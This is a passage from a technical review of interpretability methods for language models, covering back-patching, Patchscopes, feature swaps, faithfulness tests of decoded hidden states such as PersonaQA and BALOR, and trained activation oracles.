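If a researcher moves a state from layer 20 of a 32-layer model back to layer 8, the state passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time and gets 44 layers of processing instead of 32.

Back-patching repaired 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token position. These figures come from the paper's October 2024 version; an earlier version gave a maximum of 57 per cent. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at the end of the description, though by only half a percentage point in Llama 3 70B. Biran and colleagues think this may mean that these models fail most often at the second step. The most successful patches at the last token usually moved states from upper layers to much lower ones.

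A question counted as repaired if back-patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so a single pair chosen in advance would be expected to give much lower percentages than these. Back-patching "kept" 100 per cent of the correct answers for the same reason: each question needed only one pair that left the answer correct, even if most of the others ruined it.

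With so many attempts, some repairs could be lucky results of disturbing the model. Lepori and colleagues used two controls for ambiguous words, random noise and a state held fixed between the two layers. The same controls would help show whether the repairs come from luck, from extra processing or from having the information earlier.

### Repairing a question with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried a related repair on questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They combined facts into 1,104 two-hop questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer both steps separately. Of these, 33 began with a food and asked for the capital, largest city, language or currency of the food's country.

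The researchers split each question in two. They ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" by itself and saved the hidden state at its last token. They then inserted this state at the last token of "The current CEO of" and let Vicuna continue the text. If the state identifies Microsoft, the model only has to answer a one-step question about Microsoft's CEO.

| Method | Correct answers | Attempts per question |
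|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.57% | 1 |
| Prompt with "Let's think step by step" | 35.71% | 1 |
| Patching | 50% | Up to 1,600 pairs of layers |

The first and last percentages correspond to 9 and 23 of the 46 questions. The middle one doesn't match any whole number out of 46, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain why. It would match 15 out of 42, so the researchers may have scored that method on fewer questions.

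The comparison strongly favours patching, because it succeeded if any of the 1,600 combinations gave the right answer. Step-by-step reasoning also had only 20 tokens, barely one sentence, for both the reasoning and the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues knew in advance where each question divides, and so which positions to patch. They present the experiment as a proof of concept rather than a competitor to step-by-step prompting. Biran and colleagues expect step-by-step prompting to be far more effective than back-patching in practice.

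A successful repair shows that the state at the end of the description contained enough information for the later layers to produce the right answer once it was patched into a suitable place, so the failure can't be due simply to missing knowledge. In Vicuna, patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by later layers the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and copied the result onwards.

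But the repair doesn't show how the model answers a question without intervention. Patching in the state for Microsoft lets the model answer in two steps, even if it normally goes directly from Visual Basic Script to Satya Nadella. The repair also doesn't show why the model originally failed, because splitting the question removes text that may have interfered with the answer. To learn whether the model normally relies on the bridge entity, a researcher has to change that entity in a run that would otherwise succeed.

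### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge entity is Texas. Their tracing method suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and that the Texas features combine with features that promote the name of a capital, which leads the model to write "Austin".

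The researchers first suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the prompt with something that wasn't a capital.

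The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for a two-step process than a repair would be, because the answer changed to match the new bridge entity. Damage alone could have made the model stop answering "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated.

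Lindsey and colleagues also traced a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, and they conclude that it coexists with the two-step route through Texas. The swap therefore doesn't show that all of the original answer came through Texas. It may also strengthen the two-step route beyond its normal influence, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. When they swapped in places that aren't American states, some of the replacements needed larger activations to change the answer.

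Lindsey and colleagues also chose this example from the cases where their method worked. They say it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention moves information about Texas to the end of the prompt.

### Direct routes to the answer

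How often models take the direct route depends partly on the questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues that a fair test must exclude questions whose subject and answer often occur together in the training data. Biran and colleagues' filter catches only some of these questions. A model may fail to complete an odd sentence such as "The spouse of Imagine is" but still associate the song with Yoko Ono strongly enough to answer the full question.

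To get from a book's title to its author's year of birth, a model can compute the author first or learn the whole mapping from title to year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found both routes in tasks of this kind. Models tended to use the direct route when a translation existed between the embeddings of the inputs and the output vectors for the answers.

Even success on new combinations of facts doesn't require two stages in successive layers. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small models that also learned to map each bridge entity to itself. With this extra task, a single-layer transformer could answer two-hop questions it hadn't seen in training. Their analysis attributes this to a direct association between subject and answer, and they found that correct answers also coincided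 with such an association in larger, fine-tuned models. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model worked in two stages, although fine-tuning may teach a model a route that it wouldn't use otherwise.

*Layer-Order Inversion* tests the two-stage account on questions of up to four steps. It uses Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and compares when the first bridge entity appears at the subject with when the answer appears at the last token. These are the average layers for questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, before any filtering of the decoded texts:

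| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For two-step questions, the order matches what Biran and colleagues found. For four-step questions it reverses, even after the researchers filter out likely chance matches. They propose that early feed-forward layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that later attention selects among them. If so, back-patching might succeed by restoring early information about the answer rather than by giving the model time for a second step.

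Some of the early answers may still be artefacts of decoding. In three-step questions, the final answer first appears at the subject after layer 2.63 on average, but the subject appears after layer 5.34. Llama 3 is unlikely to have worked through three facts before it identified the entity they start from. Biran and colleagues had removed questions that a model might answer from part of the prompt, but the study kept them, so shortcuts could also explain some of the reversal.

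An intervention on correctly answered questions gives some support to the idea of an early hint. The researchers replaced states in an intact run with states from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, damaging early states near the end of the prompt lowered the answer's probability more than damaging states at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the subject mattered much more.

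## Tests of whether the decoded text is faithful

Decoded text is faithful if it describes what the inspected model's hidden state contains, rather than something merely plausible. This is hard to check for well-known entities, because the decoding model has usually learned the same facts as the inspected model. If the text gives Diana's correct birth year, the year could have come from either model.

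In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues tried to separate these sources. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not from its input or answers. They tested Patchscopes and a trained decoder, which is a language model with extra training in answering questions about hidden states. Their results have different implications for three claims about entities: that a hidden state identifies an entity, that it contains facts about the entity, and that this information is present by a particular layer.

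### Answering from the text alone

The simplest test leaves out the hidden state. Li and colleagues took six relations from earlier Patchscopes experiments, such as a country and its currency. One source text ends "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the decoding prompt asks for the official currency of "x". In the text-only version, Llama 3.1 8B simply received the source text followed by the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens:

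| Relation | Patchscopes | Trained decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 31% | 79% | 82% |
| A dish's country | 21% | 45% | 58% |
| An athlete's position | 41% | 66% | 59% |
| An athlete's sport | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| A product's company | 32% | 67% | 67% |
| A star's constellation | 28% | 41% | 43% |
| Average | 38% | 64% | 64% |

The trained decoder received the states of all the tokens in the source text, while Patchscopes used only one state. Even so, the trained decoder was no better on average than the same model reading the text. Ministral 8B scored 68 per cent when given the text alone, 61 with the trained decoder and 27 with Patchscopes.

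The Patchscopes figure is less certain than it appears in the table. When Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one item at a time instead of in parallel on several processors, the average rose from 38 to 49 per cent. They attribute this to non-determinism and conclude that Patchscopes are often inconsistent. But the order of the runs shouldn't matter this much unless the decoding samples words at random, so a problem in the code could also explain the difference. Both figures are below the text-only average.

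The result shows that this benchmark can't be used to determine whether a decoded fact came from the inspected model's state, but it doesn't show that the state lacked the fact. Even if the state at the end of "New Zealand" fully encoded the New Zealand dollar, the text-only run would still answer correctly, because it uses the same model with the same knowledge and has access to every token. A decoder would therefore be unlikely to do better than the text-only run.

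The original attribute-extraction experiment has the same limitation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used only facts that GPT-J could already state, so GPT-J would presumably have scored close to 100 per cent from text.

### Rebuilding the text from a hidden state

A decoder doesn't receive the source text, so it can use the text to answer questions only if the hidden states preserve it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from Llama's states at layer 15. Given the states of all tokens, the inverters reconstructed the text nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share.

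The best inverter scored 13 when given only the state at the last token. It tended to keep a sentence's structure but replace the names. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a sister of Percy and Eric Snow became a sister of Michael and Joe Swan.

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked the same questions. Texts rebuilt from all the states gave an average accuracy of 64 per cent, the same as the trained decoder. Texts rebuilt from one state gave about 31 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Patchscopes, but the Patchscopes score allowed many attempts per question. With one state from layer 15 and one decoding layer, Patchscopes scored about 10 per cent.

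A decoder could therefore reach much of its accuracy by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. It also accounts for less of the accuracy when the decoder reads a single state. On athletes' sports, the reconstructed text gave at most 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for Patchscopes, although the number of attempts could account for some of that gap.

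Inversion weakens the evidence that a state contains facts about an entity, but it can support the claim that the state contains enough information to identify the entity. If an inverter can recover "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the state at "Wales", attention must have brought information about the earlier tokens to that position, and the model needs this information to identify her. Inversion can't show that the model has combined the tokens into one representation, because an inverter could also recover the name from separate pieces of information about them.

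The poor recovery of names in this test is also weak evidence about the last subject token. The inverter worked from the last token of a text, which in the stadium example comes after the year. A stadium's full name is less useful to a model there than at the end of the name itself, where Morand and colleagues recovered up to 65 per cent of names exactly.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses inversion to make a decoder's errors easier to locate. An inverter reconstructs a text from a single hidden state without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction, with no access to the hidden state or the original text. If an answer contains a wrong name, a researcher can check whether the name was already in the reconstruction, which isn't possible when one model does both steps.

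They also compared earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the last state of passages of up to 64 tokens. On questions about the passages, Patchscopes scored 2.7 per cent, SelfIE 12 per cent, and three earlier trained decoders between 42 and 49 per cent. Summarising a passage is much harder than describing a name, so the result doesn't contradict the layer-by-layer descriptions of Diana. But the trained decoders recovered far more than Patchscopes from the same kind of state, so an uninformative Patchscopes output is poor evidence that a state holds no information. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a failed reconstruction with their own method may reflect the inverter's limits.

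### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, a test needs facts that only the inspected model has been trained on. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people, each with a country, a sport, a board game and a favourite food, drink and music genre. They trained the inspected model, but not the decoding model, on about 500 biographies and interviews per person.

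The dataset has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version gives him random attributes, such as France and skiing. The fully invented version uses made-up words, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The inspected model read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoding prompt asked for one attribute. Averaged over the six attributes, the results were:

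| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fully invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A decoder can easily seem to read a model's knowledge when it is relying on clues in the text. In the plausible version, the trained decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time, but the text alone was enough to get 36 per cent right, because a name often suggests a country. When shuffling removed that connection, the decoder's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent.

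Li and colleagues also checked how often the decoder's answers about the shuffled people matched the plausible attributes, which the inspected model had not learned in this version. The trained decoder gave the plausible country 94 per cent of the time. For example, it tended to answer "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz even when the inspected model had learned "France". They conclude that the decoder relied on its own knowledge.

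However, the inspected model may have contributed to these answers. It began as an ordinary Llama model, and training on new biographies may not have erased its association between the name and Pakistan. The state at "Aziz" could encode both countries, with Pakistan encoded more strongly. If so, the decoded text would be faithful to part of the state. A probe trained on other people could test this by measuring how strongly the state encodes each country.

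The zeros for the fully invented people also have more than one explanation. The inspected model had learned many of the facts, since it got 50 to 92 per cent of the answer tokens right when prompted directly, depending on the attribute. But the decoding model had never seen the word "Zephyrball", so even a state that clearly encoded the sport might not make it write the name. An easier test would list several invented sports in the decoding prompt and ask the model to choose one.

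The prompt may also matter. Li and colleagues confirmed that the inspected model had learned the facts with prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which require a fact to complete them, whereas "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't. If the model retrieves some facts only when the prompt requires them, the state at the end of the name may never have contained the country. The zeros therefore show that these decoders can't be relied on to express what the inspected model has learned, but not whether subject enrichment took place.

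### Many attempts at one answer

Patchscopes did better than chance on two attributes of the shuffled people, scoring 24 per cent for sports and 27 per cent for board games. As in the original attribute-extraction experiment, an answer counted as correct if any decoding layer produced it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each state allowed 32 attempts, and the scores may not reflect knowledge that only the inspected model had.

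Suppose there are ten possible answers and each attempt is an independent random guess. The chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{k}$$

If one guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is about 97 per cent. Real outputs from neighbouring layers are often similar, so the true effect is much smaller. If the 32 texts were equivalent to only three independent guesses, the chance would be 27 per cent, and with five it would be 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how many independent guesses the outputs are equivalent to.

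Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts more directly. They gave a model only the text, ran it 32 times with different random seeds, and again accepted any correct answer:

| Attribute of the shuffled people | Text only, 1 attempt | Text only, 32 attempts | Patchscopes, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Food | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drink | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Music genre | 2% | 7% | 10% |
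| Sport | 3% | 19% | 24% |
| Board game | 0% | 19% | 27% |

A text-only model, which sees no hidden state, comes close to the Patchscopes results when given 32 attempts. Its high scores are for sports and board games, where a few popular answers are correct for many people. Patchscopes are still ahead on five of the six attributes. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the text-only model's longer answers, which often run past the 20-token limit. This is plausible, but the hidden states may also contribute a little.

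Accepting any decoding layer is sometimes reasonable, because some layers suit a state better than others and a researcher testing whether a fact is decodable at all has to search for a suitable one. But the search needs a matching control. The researcher can choose the layer on separate examples and use only that layer in the test, or repeat the search with states from an unrelated entity and subtract those successes. Biran and colleagues also accepted any decoding layer, so their percentages for bridge entities need the same caution. Guessing is less of a problem when the answer is a name like "John Lennon" than when it is one of ten sports, but a song title can make his name a likely guess.

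Scoring answers by matching words can also inflate scores. Patchscopes on Ministral scored slightly above zero on the fully invented people because an answer happened to appear inside a longer word.

### When only the decoding model knows the facts

Li and colleagues next invented 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and trained the decoding model on some of them. They then used it to decode hidden states from two models, one that had learned about these people and one that hadn't. A faithful decoder should find no facts about them in the second model's states.

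| Attribute | Patchscopes, informed model | Patchscopes, uninformed model | Trained decoder, informed model | Trained decoder, uninformed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| Food | 35% | 38% | 25% | 45% |
| Drink | 33% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| Music genre | 47% | 42% | 23% | 23% |
| Sport | 34% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| Board game | 43% | 50% | 28% | 28% |

On average, decoding produced at least as many of the facts from the model that had never learned them as from the model that had. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a correct description needn't reflect what the inspected model has learned. The uninformed model's hidden states could carry the person's name, or enough of it for the decoding model to identify the person and supply the facts itself.

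The comparison between the columns isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers tested the informed model on 40 people whom the decoding model hadn't seen in training, but they describe the uninformed test as using names that the decoding model knows. Some correct answers also come from guessing among ten options, especially for Patchscopes, which gets 32 attempts. Patchscopes scored 24 per cent on countries, while the decoding model scored only 14 per cent when asked directly about its training examples, so the correct Patchscopes answers can hardly all be recall.

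The 40 unfamiliar people are a better test of what the states contain, because the decoding model couldn't recall facts about them. It had learned words such as "Zephyrball" from other people's biographies, so unfamiliar vocabulary, a possible explanation for the earlier zeros, doesn't apply here. The trained decoder was right 15 to 33 per cent of the time with a single attempt, and a simple probe did about as well, at 18 to 38 per cent. Random guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10 per cent of the time, but if some answers are more common than others, a decoder can do better by favouring them. The results are compatible with the states containing weak information about attributes, but they don't establish much more.

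Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied in *Activation Oracles*, training decoders on a wider range of tasks. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people. They trained three open models on it and, as before, gave each one only a person's name. Decoding without special training, as in Patchscopes, was right about 5 per cent of the time. Their fully trained decoders reached about 14 per cent, and a version for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

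The trained decoders had never seen the biographies, so their improvement suggests that states at a name contain some newly learned facts. But a decoder could also improve by giving shorter or more common answers. Running the same decoders on states from the original models, which hadn't learned about these people, would show how often the decoders succeed by guessing.

Karvonen and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the highest score a perfect decoder could get. Their open models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A model with such brittle knowledge may not put the facts into its states in a form that a decoder can use, so a low score could accurately reflect the states.

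Taken at face value, the PersonaQA results weaken claims about attributes more than claims about identity. A description of someone's country or sport is weak evidence that the inspected model had retrieved that fact, unless the decoding model couldn't have known or guessed it. When the decoding model gave the right facts without guessing, the uninformed model's states must have carried some information about the name. They needn't have identified a *person*, however, since the uninformed model had no information about anyone by that name.

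### Purple broccoli

A decoding model can also replace information from the source text with a more familiar association. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* with prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". When they patched the state at "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?", the model often answered green.

The largest set paired each of 1,146 nouns with the two colours that most often occurred near it in a large sample of web text. A model counted as biased on a noun if, without any context, it chose the more common colour in both orders of the options. The number of such nouns ranged from 166 for Llama 2 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B. Smaller sets tested associations between people or occupations and gender, culture or age.

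For each colour noun, the source text mentioned the less common colour. Gong and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often the decoded answer gave that colour, averaged over both orders of the options. They report that faithfulness was 18.84 per cent lower on average for the biased nouns than for the others, with differences ranging from 11.84 to 28.47 per cent.

Word frequency explains part of the bias. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap between the two colours multiplied the odds that a model was biased by 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. But the gap alone predicted biased nouns only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58 to 0.62), so a researcher can't use it to tell in advance which descriptions to distrust.

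The experiment also provides evidence that the patched state carries information from its context. Without context, the models chose the common colour for every biased noun in both orders. After the patch, they chose the less common one 23 to 48 per cent of the time. Some of this change may come from replacing the word "broccoli" with "x", which could weaken the association with green. Patching in the state from a sentence that mentions no colour would separate the two effects.

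The wording of the decoding prompt can also affect the decoded text. Li and colleagues inserted false suggestions into the prompt. When the prompt for the New Zealand coin stated that the currency must be the shekel, the trained decoder answered that it was the shekel. When another prompt only tentatively suggested the forint, the decoder answered that it was the New Zealand dollar. The hidden state was the same in both cases, so the first answer can't have been a faithful report of what it contained.

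### Subtracting the usual answer

Gong and colleagues propose a correction called Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration (BALOR). It runs the decoding prompt twice, once with the patched state and once with the noun typed in place of "x". The second run has no context, so its logits show the model's usual answer. BALOR strengthens the logits from the patched run and subtracts the usual ones:

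$$p_{\text{BALOR}}(y) = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,l_{\text{patched}}(y) - \alpha\,l_{\text{typed}}(y)\right]$$

Suppose "green" gets a logit of 5 and "purple" 4 in the patched run, while in the typed run they get 6 and 2. The ordinary Patchscope answers "green". With $\alpha = 1$, "green" gets $2 \times 5 - 6 = 4$ and "purple" gets $2 \times 4 - 2 = 6$, so the answer becomes "purple". The subtraction favors "purple" because the patch raised its logit from 2 to 4, while lowering that of "green" from 6 to 5.

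The table shows how often the decoded answer gave the less common colour. In one version of the test, the prompt offered two colours. In the other, the model completed the sentence freely after a few examples:

| Model | Two options, original | Two options, BALOR | Free answer, original | Free answer, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 72% | 14% | 70% |
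| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 56% | 11% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 73% | 18% | 69% |

These results come from the more stable version of BALOR, one of two, which feeds the same generated words to both runs. The largest gain with two options is 33 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B. A gain of this size would be well over 100 per cent relative to the original score, but the paper's abstract calls it a relative improvement of 33 per cent.

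Some of the corrected scores are still low. Because the two options were presented in both orders, a model that always picked the first would score 50 per cent, so Llama 2's 49 per cent is not evidence of faithful decoding. BALOR also didn't score highest in every comparison. In the free-answer version of the gender task, it reached only 38 per cent, whereas telling Llama 2 to use only internal evidence from the input raised its score from 35 to 82 per cent.

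A more serious concern is that the source texts always mention the less common attribute, so a method that penalised the usual answer would do well on this test even if it ignored the hidden state. Suppose the source text says "green broccoli", and the patched run gives "green" 4 and "purple" 2. If the typed run again gives "green" 6 and "purple" 2, BALOR with $\alpha = 2$ scores "green" at 0 and "purple" at 2, and wrongly answers "purple". Tests with source texts that mention the usual attribute would show how often this happens.

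BALOR also needs a different contrast for descriptions of named entities. If the second run contained the full name "Diana, Princess of Wales", the method would subtract what the model normally generates about Diana, which is the information a researcher hopes to find. A second run containing only "Wales" or "Princess of Wales" would be a better contrast. Whatever remained after the subtraction would then depend on the rest of the name, which could help show whether "Diana" in the layer 6 description came from the hidden state or from the title.

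### Dating the description layer by layer

Li and colleagues also applied the layer-by-layer method from the Diana experiment to the people with shuffled attributes. The table shows how often the text contained the attribute from the shuffled version:

| Inspected model | Decoding model | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Trained on the shuffled facts | Ordinary | 2% | 3% | 3% |
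| Trained on the shuffled facts | Trained on the shuffled facts | 31% | 35% | 19% |

Knowledge made no difference when only the inspected model had it. The table has no result for an ordinary inspected model paired with a trained decoding model. If that pair also scored about 30 per cent, the decoding model would be supplying the facts by itself. The paper's discussion describes the middle row as this pair, but the table and its caption both list the ordinary model as the decoder. The results for fully invented people suggest that the decoding model could supply many of the facts, but they come from a different test.

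The bottom row shows that descriptions decoded from layer 1 are already almost as accurate as those from any later layer, even though only one attention step has been able to bring in the earlier part of the name. With only 72 people in the dataset, the surname may often be enough for the decoding model to recognise someone and recall the facts itself. The layer at which a fact first appears in a description therefore doesn't show when the inspected model retrieved it.

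Changes in the decoded text from layer to layer are better evidence of what the hidden states contain. Vicuna's knowledge is the same whichever state it decodes, so it alone can't explain why "Will Smith" is decoded as the Smithsonian at earlier layers and as an actor at later ones. If the decoding layer is fixed, as in Hussein and colleagues' version, the difference must come from the state. These changes therefore still support the claim that information about a name's earlier tokens reaches its last token over several layers.

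In one further test, some knowledge that only the inspected model had did reach the decoded text. Li and colleagues listed a person's shuffled attributes without the name, ended the text with "Their name is", and decoded the state from layers 20 to 31. The inspected model had learned the shuffled attributes, but the decoding model had learned only the plausible ones, so it couldn't work out the name from the list. With states from the last two layers, it still produced part of the right name in 14 per cent of cases. The figure was zero when neither model had learned the shuffled attributes.

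The decoder never produced the full name. By the last layers, the inspected model was about to write the first name, and its hidden state probably contained little more than that prediction. Li and colleagues note that the logit lens would suit such a case better. When they removed "Their name is", the score fell to zero.

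## Decoders trained to describe hidden states

The decoding model in a Patchscope isn't trained to describe hidden states, so it may describe the placeholder instead of the inserted state, and researchers often have to search many layers for one that gives a sensible answer. Training can reduce both problems by teaching a model to read states that are always inserted at the same place. The trained decoder still has its own knowledge, though, and may add facts about Diana that the state doesn't contain. Training also requires a way to judge whether a description is correct, which is difficult because nobody knows everything a hidden state contains.

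### Questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a decoder to answer questions about hidden states, using questions whose answers are known from the source text. In one training example, reproduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant to put a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The decoder receives a hidden state from this conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes.

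Karvonen and colleagues used the same approach for their activation oracles, but with a wider mix of about one million examples. These include questions about instructions given to the model, classification tasks, and requests for the tokens around the saved hidden states. An oracle is a copy of the inspected model with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each hidden state, followed by a question.

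Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula for inserting a state. If $h_k$ is the state from the inspected model and $r_k$ is the oracle's own state at the placeholder in an early layer, the oracle continues with

$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

where $s$ is normally 1. A Patchscope overwrites $r_k$, whereas this formula keeps it and adds the direction of $h_k$, scaled to the same length. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because overwriting made the vectors at these positions about five orders of magnitude longer during training. Some of the placeholder therefore remains, but the oracle meets it in every training example and can learn to ignore it.

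This training rewards correct answers regardless of how the oracle produces them. An oracle that recovers the phrase "Princess of Wales" from the hidden state and then infers who she is receives the same reward as one that reads out an identity already represented there.

### Vague and invented answers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tries to correct two common faults in decoders' answers. Some answers are too generic to be proved wrong, and others contain invented details. The paper attributes these faults partly to LatentQA's questions, many of which are about details of a complicated prompt. If the hidden states don't preserve those details, the decoder can only learn to guess.

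Their replacement questions come from the reasoning that the inspected model writes before it answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the inspected model's hidden states for that text. Such questions are meant to discourage text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the source text and answers from that.

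Bauer and colleagues also built AObench, a set of eleven tasks for comparing oracles, with scores adjusted for chance. An oracle trained with the original method scored 0.244. New questions alone raised the score to 0.310. The full set of changes, which included giving states from five neighbouring layers to the oracle, raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

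Invented details became more common at first, which the researchers attribute to the answers being more specific. Allowing for this, they report that the score for avoiding hallucinations rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. The score is an average over four tasks, including predicting numbers in an equation, so it isn't the percentage of an oracle's claims that are true.

One AObench task would suit the study of names particularly well. It checks whether the oracle's answers differ for states taken from identical tokens in different contexts. An oracle that relied only on the word "Georgia" would give the same answer whether the state came from a text about Tbilisi or one about Atlanta. Different answers would show that the state carries information from its context, but not that the inspected model had already determined which Georgia was meant, because the oracle might infer that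 from the same information.

Bauer and colleagues don't apply this task to names. AObench includes PersonaQA, but they report a broad improvement that no single task accounts for and draw no separate conclusion about people.

They also found that oracles make up less when they receive states from more positions. On a task about why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the state at the final token and 2.10 with the last 50 states. To test whether the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents Diana, a researcher would need to give the oracle only the state at "Wales", but the oracle is less reliable with a single state. If it also receives the states at "Diana" and "Princess", it can put the name together itself, even if the state at "Wales" doesn't represent her.

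Oracles' descriptions of early layers are also hard to interpret. The standard recipe trains oracles on states from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, and Bauer and colleagues got the best single-layer results at about 62 per cent. Models seem to join the tokens of a name well before that depth. In a 36-layer model, the earliest training states come from around layer 9, so a poor description of a state from layer 3 may only mean that the oracle wasn't trained on states from such an early layer.

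### Agreement and stated confidence

An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of estimating how likely an answer is to be right. They used models that had each learned one of 20 secret words and would hint at it without writing it. Each oracle received the hidden states at the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me" and had to name the word. The 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

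Text inversion can't explain success here because the word never appears in the text. The prompts are also the same for every word, so an oracle without the hidden states could be right at most one time in 20.

One method asks the oracle the same question twenty times and uses the share of the most common answer as its confidence. Another asks the oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. A third gives the oracle all 20 words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all:

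| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The stated confidence was nearly always high, and Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" for almost every sample. On average, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 56 to 78 percentage points, compared with 6 to 18 points for agreement at the default sampling temperature.

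Filtering for this agreement can improve accuracy. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues asked for ten answers in each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The filter kept 19.4 per cent of the cases, and 94.3 per cent of those were right, compared with 46.6 per cent without the filter.

The oracles also had more information than their free answers showed. Most wrong answers contained none of the 20 candidate words, often because the oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the right word could still be identified by comparing the candidates. An oracle's failure to name Diana is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't identify her. A better test would compare the probabilities the oracle assigns to the names of several princesses.

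Agreement may be much less informative for real names, because it measures how consistently the oracle gives an answer, not where the answer came from. In the secret-word task, some wrong answers copied a word from the prompt or from the oracle's own question, but agreement on these was usually lower than on correct answers. Wrong answers could be more consistent for a familiar name, since a phrase like "Princess of Wales" strongly suggests Diana. Li and colleagues' trained decoder nearly always gave the country that suited a person's name, even when the inspected model had learned a different one. It might well repeat the same mistake if asked about the same person twenty times.

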